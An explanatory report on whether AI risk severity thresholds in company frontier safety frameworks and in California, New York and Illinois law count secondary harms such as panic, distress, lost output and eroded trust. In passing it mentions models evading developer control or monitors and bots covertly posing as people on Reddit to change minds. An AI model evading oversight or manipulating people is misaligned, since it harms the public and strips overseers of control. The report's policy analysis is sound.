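# Counting secondary societal harms in AI risk severity thresholds

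## What severity thresholds do and what counts as a secondary harm

A severity threshold is a stated amount of harm above which a risk or an incident triggers stricter duties. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, include such thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their published rules for testing models and deciding when they need safeguards. Legislators also write thresholds into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident of a listed kind. The AI company Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block models only above the same two figures, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The European Union's AI Act uses a broader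 term, systemic risk, for a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread through the market.

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word for risks that reach about a tenth of the world's population, or 800 million people, while in California 51 deaths are enough. Most thresholds count deaths, serious injuries and financial losses, and it is often unclear whether they would also cover mass panic, a bank run, or the public's loss of trust in its health ministry.

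### The three jobs of a threshold

A developer could study thousands of ways its models might hurt someone, and a severity threshold narrows the list. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI most closely tracks only capabilities that could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Smaller harms may still get attention elsewhere in the company, but they do not start this process.

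Developers also use the same figure to help decide when a model needs safeguards. Nobody can count a model's victims before its release, so developers pick a severity of harm and trace the steps by which a model could help cause it. The level of ability at which those steps become realistic is called a *capability threshold*. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI sets one capability threshold at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A model that crosses it must have safeguards before release.

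Once a model is in use, companies use thresholds to sort incidents. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff judge how severe a possible safety incident is, investigate it, and check whether the law requires the company to report it. Governments want these reports partly because they know so little about AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about these risks for later policy, and points to similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Kinds of harm outside the reporting rules may never enter that evidence, which would give the people who write the next threshold less reason to include them.

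Incident reporting differs from the other two jobs in its timing. A developer that selects risks or plans safeguards is forecasting harm, so it can include slow effects. An incident report may be due before those effects appear.

### Severity, probability and capability

Risk combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A 1% chance of 5,000 deaths has the same expected toll as 50 certain deaths, but only the first crosses a severity threshold of 1,000 deaths.

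In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a limit on likelihood and severity together a *risk threshold*. Older industries have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

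AI developers seldom state how likely a severe harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI a score of zero for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the company defines severe harm without giving a probability for any specific risk. The omission is understandable. Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues concede, and it is much easier to test a model's abilities than to estimate the chance that someone will misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

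Under this arrangement, developers choose which harms to count long before they make the decisions this choice affects. If a developer starts with deaths and financial losses, its analysts will look for ways a model could cause them, and its tests will measure the abilities involved. A model's ability to frighten a city without injuring anyone could then go unmeasured, even though nobody decided to ignore it. *Harmful manipulation*, the use of AI to distort beliefs or behaviour in ways that lead to serious harm, is the area most exposed to this problem. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but describes its approach to manipulation as still at an early stage.

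### Direct and secondary harm

*Direct harm* is death, injury or physical damage that the hazard itself causes. *Secondary harm* comes from how people, markets or institutions respond to an event, or to false beliefs about it.

Public health officials already make a similar distinction between direct and indirect deaths. *Death Certification During Disasters and Severe Weather* (2026), a set of fact sheets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, contains sample certificates for both. One records the direct death of a pedestrian who was struck on the head by a tree limb that broke during Superstorm Sandy. Another records the indirect death of a patient with kidney failure, who died after Hurricane Ian because floods had closed the roads to dialysis. This death is indirect because the storm created the unsafe conditions but did not itself kill the patient. The longer guide behind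 the fact sheets also lists radiation exposure among the direct causes.

UNDRR's *Economic loss* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations disaster-risk office, defines direct loss as the value of destroyed physical assets, such as a wrecked factory. Indirect loss is the resulting decline in economic value added, through interrupted business, broken supply chains, temporary unemployment or falling share prices. PreventionWeb's *Direct and indirect losses* also counts effects on people's wellbeing as indirect losses.

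"Indirect" and "secondary" overlap but don't mean the same thing. The dialysis patient's death was indirect but not secondary, because it was caused by a flooded road and had little to do with how anyone reacted to the storm. When an evacuee dies in a shelter, the death is secondary because it follows from someone's decision about how to respond to danger. The difference matters for AI because people can respond to a hazard that doesn't exist. If a forged warning of a chemical leak empties a town, there is no direct harm, and any harm that follows is secondary.

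Some secondary harms are psychological. A *psychological casualty* is a person whose distress after an event is serious enough to need care or to impair daily life. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. In *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) found 142 suicides in roughly the next six months, compared with 104 in the same months a year earlier. Death certificates record suicides but not survivors who cannot sleep or go back to work.

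*Economic disruption* is lost output, income or trade beyond the value of anything physically destroyed. For example, a fabricated statement might convince depositors that a sound bank is insolvent. They withdraw their money, the bank closes, and firms that kept their accounts there cannot pay wages, even though nothing was physically destroyed.

*Lost institutional trust* is harder to see because the damage may not appear until a later event. Residents who evacuated because of a forged order may stay home when a real one comes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes the erosion of trust in society among the metrics a threshold might use, alongside casualties and damage to infrastructure.

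The word "secondary" describes how a harm is caused, not how large it is, and a secondary harm can be many times larger than the direct harm.

The clearest case is the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Radiation doses to the general public were low and carried a very low likelihood of physical health effects, according to *Comparative risk assessment of non-communicable diseases by evacuation scenario*. But more than 150,000 residents had to evacuate, and over 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon after it, of conditions such as kidney failure and hypothermia. They had received no excessive radiation, and *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* attributes their deaths to the interruption of their medical care. Deaths indirectly related to the disaster in Fukushima Prefecture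 eventually passed 1,700, and *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* links them mainly to the physical and mental stress of life as an evacuee. That total covers the earthquake as well as the nuclear accident, so not all of it can be attributed to the reactors. Even so, a threshold that counted only radiation injuries to the public would have included almost none of the harm from the nuclear accident.

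Hurricane Maria is a less clear-cut example. The first official toll was 64, and a study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government later estimated 2,975. Part of the gap reflects poor counting, because Puerto Rico had not yet adopted the CDC's procedure for certifying disaster deaths, so 64 was unreliable even as a count of direct deaths. But much of the increase in deaths came from conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and sepsis, which is more consistent with losing access to routine care than with being injured by the storm.

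### The four choices inside every threshold

Anyone who writes a severity threshold chooses, explicitly or implicitly, which harms to name, what unit to count them in, where an incident begins and ends, and how long a causal chain to accept.

Raman and colleagues point out that people's tolerance for a risk may differ considerably depending on whether they measure its effect on quality of life or the number of lives lost. An event that killed 40 people and left 100,000 too distressed to work for a year would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, unless a year of incapacity counted as a serious injury.

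Deaths and dollars can't be added together without a common unit, and neither measures distress. Health economists measure both death and illness in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to illness weighted by its severity. If a condition has a weight of 0.2, living with it for five years counts as one DALY, the same as dying a year early.

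Governments also convert deaths into money using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. This figure is based on the value of small reductions in risk across many people and does not measure what any particular person's life is worth.

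A *death-equivalent* is an amount of non-fatal harm judged as bad as one death under a stated conversion rate. Lowering the rate from 40 DALYs per death to 20 doubles the count for 2,000 DALYs of distress, from 50 death-equivalents to 100.

SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, and OpenAI's governance framework also refers to a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would total $2 billion, but none would come near a $1 billion threshold on its own. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to address small harms that compound as well as single catastrophes, which requires a rule for deciding when many events count as one incident.

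The period over which deaths are counted matters just as much. Cowan and colleagues started their count a week before Hurricane Maria made landfall, to include people who died while preparing for it, and stopped at the end of March 2018. They found 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year before. Many residents had left the island by then, and applying the study's two death rates (501 and 568 per 100,000) to the smaller population raises the excess to roughly 2,200. Other methods give different totals. *Excess mortality in the United States during the first three months* cites an estimate of between 1,069 and 1,568 deaths, while *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* cites a Harvard survey that suggested perhaps 4,645. The hurricane would therefore meet a threshold of 2,000 deaths under only some of these methods.

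Officials can count only the harm a hazard causes directly, or they can also count the harm that follows from it. OpenAI keeps the causal chain fairly short when it chooses which capabilities to track. Severe harm must be felt at once, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. In Japan, local committees decide which deaths count as disaster-related. The surgeon Toyoaki Sawano explained in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that "disaster-related death" is a legal term, not a medical one. Bereaved families have to apply, the committees have no uniform standards, and some certify deaths without a medical evaluation.

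The broadest rule in common use is *but-for counting*, which attributes to a cause all the harm that would not have happened without it. The CDC fact sheets apply it one death at a time: "But for the hurricane, would the person have died when they did?" The sample death certificates include indirect deaths, such as a man's heart attack after shovelling snow and a fatal chainsaw accident during the clearing of a fallen tree. Epidemiologists apply the same test to whole populations. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* combined 16 forecasting models to estimate how many people would have died in each county without a cyclone, and compared that estimate with the actual number of deaths.

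But-for counting does not divide harm among causes. Suppose an AI model writes a false flood warning, a local official repeats it without checking, and a frightened driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have lived without any one of the three, so the whole death is attributed to each of them. This causes no problem on a death certificate, because nobody adds up each cause's share. But a threshold for AI persuasion that counted this way would attribute to one false message every death, bankruptcy and breakdown that followed from it, however many other people had to act before the harm occurred.

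## What AI developers' safety frameworks count as severe harm

OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of deaths, injuries and economic damage. Google, Anthropic and Meta describe the worst harms without giving figures. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, published figures in 2025 and dropped them in 2026. None of the five mentions psychological harm in its definition, and those that name damage to society or democracy give no way to measure it.

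### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI has two frameworks that define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets the higher threshold, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, used looser wording. It applied to any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". OpenAI later replaced "many" with "thousands", which made the threshold easier to apply, and "severe harm" with "grave injury", which may have narrowed it. For example, disabling post-traumatic stress after an attack is clearly a severe harm, but OpenAI might not consider it a grave injury.

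"Economic damage" can include lost output and trade, so a bank run could count if the losses were large enough. A panic that cost a country $50 billion would not reach the threshold.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with laws in California and the EU. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older threshold is about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would meet the new definition but not the old one.

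The lower figures did not replace the higher ones. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

In the newer wording, "property damages or losses" could mean only damaged or lost property, or any kind of loss, such as wages that firms can't pay after a bank run. OpenAI also mentions only deaths, while California's law counts serious injuries too. OpenAI probably still counts injuries, because it says its systemic risks include everything California defines as catastrophic, and it presents its own figures as examples of severe harm.

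OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation, including campaigns to "undermine democratic processes", as one of four risk categories in the newer framework. It sets out three tiers of model ability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may address this risk better than testing the model beforehand.

### xAI's changing definition

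In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on weapons of mass destruction and on cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It covered requests with a foreseeable, non-trivial chance of killing more than 100 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, by either means. A forged statement that started a bank run could easily cost $1 billion, but it would fall outside this scope because it would involve neither such a weapon nor an attack on infrastructure.

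By the end of December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) covered catastrophic risk as California law defines it. The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30. It contains no figure for deaths or dollars, but it names more kinds of harm, recognizing that severe harm may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

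xAI also commits to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Its possible sources of information include surveys, interviews with members of the public and community consultations, which it may use to study how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. These methods could detect distress or lost trust that a death count would miss, but xAI does not state how much of either would be unacceptable. In ten months, the company went from a narrow definition with clear numbers to a broad one with none.

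### Definitions without figures

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets separate capability thresholds for *severe* and *significant* harm. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, which Google introduced in this version, cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google assesses the remaining risk at both levels, but only a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptably low.

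Version 3.1 also introduced a glossary, but it doesn't define "severe" or "significant" or give a figure for either. An outsider therefore can't tell whether 50 deaths would be severe, significant or neither. The new tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from AI that automates AI research or acts against its developers' intentions. Harmful manipulation has only a critical level, so no level covers a manipulation campaign that could do significant but not severe harm. Google may add tracked levels for other risks later.

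In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The last phrase could cover a collapse of trust in banks or elections across many countries. Anthropic addresses California's numerical threshold in separate compliance documents, so it too uses two standards.

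Anthropic comes closest to giving a benchmark in a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, where it says it is concerned about weapons that could have consequences comparable to, or worse than, those of COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, and it also closed schools, shut down businesses and left many people isolated. Anthropic does not specify which of these consequences it means.

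Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes, which Meta defines as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects on humanity. For cyberattacks, the outcome is "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Meta gives no figure for either and does not specify whether a casualty must be physically hurt.

One of Meta's cyber outcomes is mass fraud, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks winning someone's trust before taking their savings. No single victim's loss would be catastrophic, so Meta must be adding up many small crimes, which a single-incident rule might not allow. Because the victims lose their money by acting on a false belief, Meta already counts some harm from deception, but only if it ends in casualties or financial loss, which excludes the victims' distress.

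*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Meta's earlier wording for this outcome, "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations", which Meta has since changed to "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations". The older phrase more clearly included knock-on effects, such as the jobs lost when a defrauded company closes.

Microsoft and Amazon have also published frameworks, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares with others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies OpenAI, xAI and the startup Magic as having put figures on severe harm, but attributes no such figures to Microsoft or Amazon.

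### The definitions side by side

The table shows which harms the five companies name when they define severe harm or describe their risk categories. "Not mentioned" means that the company doesn't name the harm, which it may or may not have excluded deliberately.

| Framework | Deaths | Injuries | Money | Psychological harm | Trust or democratic harm | Incident boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
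| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands, counted together with grave injuries | Thousands, counted together with deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, not only to property | Not mentioned | Disruption of public life, without a measure | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 | Not mentioned, except through California's definition | $1 billion of property damages or losses | Not mentioned | Undermined democratic processes, without a measure | Single incident |
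| Google (April 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Changed beliefs and behavior, if they lead to severe harm | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No figure; comparison with COVID-19 for novel weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Destabilized global systems, without a measure | Not mentioned |
| Meta (April 2026) | "Large-scale casualties", no figure | Possibly included in "casualties" | "Significant financial loss", no figure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; fraud losses span many victims |
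| xAI (June 2026) | No figure | Serious injury, no figure | Harm to property, no figure | Not mentioned; "public health" might include it | Fundamental rights and society as a whole, without a measure | Not mentioned |

Some frameworks use terms such as "grave injury", "casualties" or "public health" without specifying whether these include mental illness, so analysts could interpret them either way.

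The phrases that include secondary harm may have little effect on decisions. OpenAI warns that a novel biological weapon could cause millions of deaths and "significantly disrupt public life". But millions of deaths would far exceed OpenAI's threshold even without counting the disruption. Disruption would matter only in an event with few deaths, and OpenAI's general definition of severe harm does not mention it.

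### How secondary harm drops out

A narrow definition of severe harm also narrows the search for threat models, the ways an AI system could cause that harm. Google sets its critical levels by analyzing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them.

Meta describes this process in the most detail. One of the catastrophic outcomes it lists is a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta turns this into a scenario in which an AI system helps someone break into a network with typical defenses. It then lists abilities that would help, such as mapping a complex network or writing malware that evades detection, and chooses tests for them.

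The first tests are simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. If its success rate with ten attempts at each challenge stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. A stronger model moves on to realistic attacks on networks of many machines. Completing even one of the hardest attacks from start to finish without triggering the standard alarms can be enough for a high-risk rating.

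These tests measure hacking ability, not how many people an attack would kill or how much it would cost. Meta makes that judgment earlier, when it chooses the outcome, and considers consequences again only at certain points in testing. For example, when Meta tests whether a model can exploit serious flaws in popular software, it selects flaws that could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

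Capability tests can in principle work as well for secondary harm as for deaths. A company could test whether a model can write emergency alerts that people can't tell from real ones, just as it tests whether a model can break into a network. But it would first have to treat mass panic as an outcome worth preventing, and then describe how a forged alert could cause it.

Even a broader definition might not be enough, because OpenAI and Meta also restrict which risks they track. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant capability, and a scenario in which the harm is severe enough. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that people could not achieve it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The harm must also be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy.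 Meta has similar criteria but does not list measurability separately.

Many secondary harms would be hard to count under these criteria. Depression after a disaster can last for years, but much of it appears late, and doctors can treat it. Trust in a health ministry may decline slowly, and the ministry can try to win it back. People spread hoaxes long before generative AI, so a company would need evidence that AI makes hoaxes cheaper or larger, or lets new groups create them. A bank run fits better, because it happens fast and the causal path is easy to describe. It would still have to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to count under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

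Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes. However, when Meta discusses the benefits of AI, it observes that both risks and benefits emerge gradually. If so, the criterion could exclude many important risks, unless they are also irremediable.

Google gives less weight to slow harm when it decides how well to protect a manipulative model from theft. It argues that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself, so very costly security measures are harder to justify.

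There are good reasons to keep the list short. A company has only so many testers, and a safeguard that stops a biological attack also prevents the panic that would follow, so leaving out secondary harm may make little difference when it comes from the same event as the deaths. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI decided to handle persuasion risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. There is a case for monitoring, because the effect of a manipulative message depends on who receives it and what they already believe, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

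These arguments are weakest for events with no direct harm, such as a false alarm or a run on a sound bank. Safeguards against weapons might not prevent such events. Monitoring might detect them, but without a severity threshold, staff would have no agreed point for imposing stricter measures.

Developers already make an exception to counting casualties when the risk is loss of control. Meta treats the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome, for example when the company can no longer monitor what a model is doing. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, but does not try to list every possible catastrophe because many may be unforeseeable.

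A developer could treat lost institutional trust the same way, because its damage also tends to come later. But while Meta can give a model a task and see whether it evades a monitor, it has no comparable way to test whether a model would weaken a whole country's trust in its health ministry.

### What outside scorers found

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and give equal weight to how companies identify risks, analyze them, reduce them and govern the whole process.

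The researchers scored every company on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the remaining areas, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%. The researchers consider their criteria aspirational, so the low scores partly reflect how new AI risk management is.

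The companies did especially badly at setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Partial attempts at this earned 10%, which Meta got for hoping to encourage better quantification of risks, and OpenAI and Magic for putting some figures on severe harm.

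A threshold based only on severity may ignore secondary harm, however likely that harm is. For example, it may cover an event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 5,000 people but ignore one with a 50% chance of leaving 20,000 people too distressed to work. A risk tolerance that included probability would let a company compare the two events, provided it also had a way to weigh distress against death.

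Companies scored higher when they only had to describe their tolerance in words. Meta scored 75% for listing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, and xAI scored 50% for its threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored only 10% because it referred to severe harm without defining it. Google has since added its glossary, but this does not solve the problem, and xAI has removed the figures on which its score was based.

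The scores are based on what companies have published, and their practices may be better or worse. The scores also involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have replaced their frameworks since the assessment, so their scores are out of date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the latest.

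A high score would not show that a company counts secondary harm. The researchers checked whether companies had made certain commitments, but did not judge how well designed those commitments were, so a company could score well with a threshold that was far too high. Their example of a suitable risk tolerance uses economic damage for cyberattacks and fatalities for chemical and biological weapons, so a company could follow it exactly without considering distress or lost trust.

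The researchers checked whether each company had a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed, which could reveal missing harms. No company scored above 10% on this measure. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, but neither described a process designed to find them.

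## What laws and official codes count as severe harm

Companies can rewrite their definitions of severe harm at any time, as xAI did twice within a year. Laws change more slowly and bind everyone they cover. California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition, which sets numeric thresholds for casualties and property damage. The European Union has several broader definitions with almost no numeric thresholds.

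### California's definition, clause by clause

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the things the law lists. Even a very large harm is excluded if it doesn't meet these conditions.

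Deaths can count even if the hazard causes them indirectly. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 20 people, and another 35 patients die while nearby hospitals evacuate. The law does not limit the count to the 20 people who were poisoned. A developer could still argue that its model did not materially contribute to the other 35 deaths, because the hospitals chose to evacuate. The law does not define "materially contribute", so the argument might succeed.

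Distress is a harder case because SB 53 does not define "serious injury" either. Other clauses are narrower. Losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or "bodily injury", and a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities to an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". If legislators chose "bodily" and "physical" to exclude mental illness, the absence of both words from the main definition suggests that disabling post-traumatic stress could count. But they may have used all three phrases interchangeably, and most people who read "death or serious injury" will think of broken bones before depression. Courts are supposed to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which slightly favors the broader reading. Fear that passes within a few days would probably not count under either reading.

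The law counts the dead and injured together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. It does not combine casualties with property losses, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in property losses falls just short of both limits.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen bank deposits would probably count, and stolen trade secrets might too. Lost output fits less well, because a factory that closes for a month after a false alarm never owned the sales it would have made, and its workers never owned the wages they would have earned. OpenAI's looser paraphrase might cover this lost income, but the law refers only to property.

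The law also excludes any fall in the value of equity, such as company shares. Such a fall could be the largest loss in the first hours of a financial panic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on the bill, lists the exclusion among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The exclusion may also help clarify what "loss of property" means. Legislators would not have needed it if a fall in value could never be a loss of property, so a fall in the value of bonds or houses might still count. But they may have added the exclusion only as a precaution.

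After a bank run, shareholders' losses would not count. Depositors' losses would be much more likely to count if their savings were permanently gone. Lost wages and trade in the surrounding economy could be the largest part of the harm, but they would probably not count.

Lost trust could count only through its consequences, because it is not itself a death, an injury or a loss of property. If a forged flood warning made residents distrust a real one a year later, and they drowned as a result, a developer could still argue that the flood was a separate incident.

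The law does not specify where a single incident begins and ends. If an AI agent runs the same scam on a million people over six months, a prosecutor could call it one incident because one agent followed one plan, while the developer could call it a million small thefts. A gradual loss of trust caused by many unrelated falsehoods would be much harder to present as one incident.

### The list of conduct

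The biggest obstacle to counting secondary harm is the requirement that the model do one of three things. It must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense.

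Most harmful persuasion fails this test regardless of how many casualties it causes. A forged warning of a chemical leak that empties a town, for example, involves no weapon. If a person asked the model to write the warning and then sent it out, a human was in charge. Even if an AI agent did everything alone, spreading a false alarm isn't one of the four listed crimes. A scam that tricks people into handing over their savings could count as theft by false pretense, but a rumor that ruins a bank and earns its author nothing probably could not.

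Whether deaths count can depend on details that make no difference to the victims. If an unsupervised agent broke into an official alert system to send a false warning, that would be a cyberattack, and deaths in the resulting panic could count. They could also count if the model had first escaped its developer's control. If a person had instead requested the same warning and posted it on social media, the same deaths might not count.

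SB 53 has three further exclusions. The first covers risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This might cover a rumor that a model repeats from a news site, but not one that it invents. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which could matter if the government used a model to influence public opinion abroad. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

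"Materially contribute" is a stricter test than the but-for test. If officials would have ignored a forged warning because of its spelling mistakes, a model that corrected them might meet the but-for test, but its contribution would be much harder to call material. The stricter test therefore reduces the risk of attributing every consequence of a false belief to AI, but it doesn't specify how much help is enough.

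### Why the open questions may stay open

Courts may get few chances to settle what these phrases mean. Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law's publication and reporting rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders may not learn how developers and officials interpret "serious injury." The state will publish anonymized summaries of the reports each year, starting in 2027.

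An employee's retaliation suit could reach court sooner. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and lets them sue over retaliation. If someone lost their job after warning that a model could cause mass psychological harm, the judge might have to decide whether that harm could be a serious injury.

The law's own review process is unlikely to change which harms it covers. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies covered. It has no matching duty to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the harms covered.

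The committee's analysis informed legislators about several secondary harms. It describes deepfakes intended to influence elections, chatbots that can be more persuasive than humans, and a secret experiment in which bots posed as real people on Reddit to change users' minds. It warns that such manipulation, on a large scale, could undermine democratic institutions, and it also mentions labor market disruption. None of these harms appears in the definition the committee was considering.

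According to the analysis, SB 53 is much narrower than an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 through amendments that dropped a requirement for independent audits, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Given this history, a court could reasonably hesitate to read psychological or social harm into the law, since legislators had discussed such harms but did not name them.

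### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with a different threshold. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarized it as a "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that version as closer to California's law, with some of the same key definitions.

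The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register with the state. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration is already open, and in November the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, with the same figures and list of conduct. It also excludes lost equity value. The uncertainties about distress and lost output in California therefore apply in New York too.

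The two laws differ more in how they handle incidents. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. Both periods depend on when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that discovers delayed harm months later may still have to report it. Both states also accept amended reports, which could add deaths or illnesses that appear after the first report.

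New York's law explicitly lets a developer argue that another person, organization or factor may be responsible for the harm. This would matter most when a long chain of people passed on or acted on a false message. The law does not specify how to divide responsibility among them.

Starting in 2028, the New York office that receives incident reports must also publish an annual report with any recommended changes to the law. Unlike California's review, the report is not limited to definitions of models and developers, so the office could propose adding psychological or economic harm.

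Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. If a court or regulator in one state decides whether "serious injury" includes mental illness, officials in the other states will probably take note of the decision, although they won't have to follow it.

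### Systemic risk in the European Union

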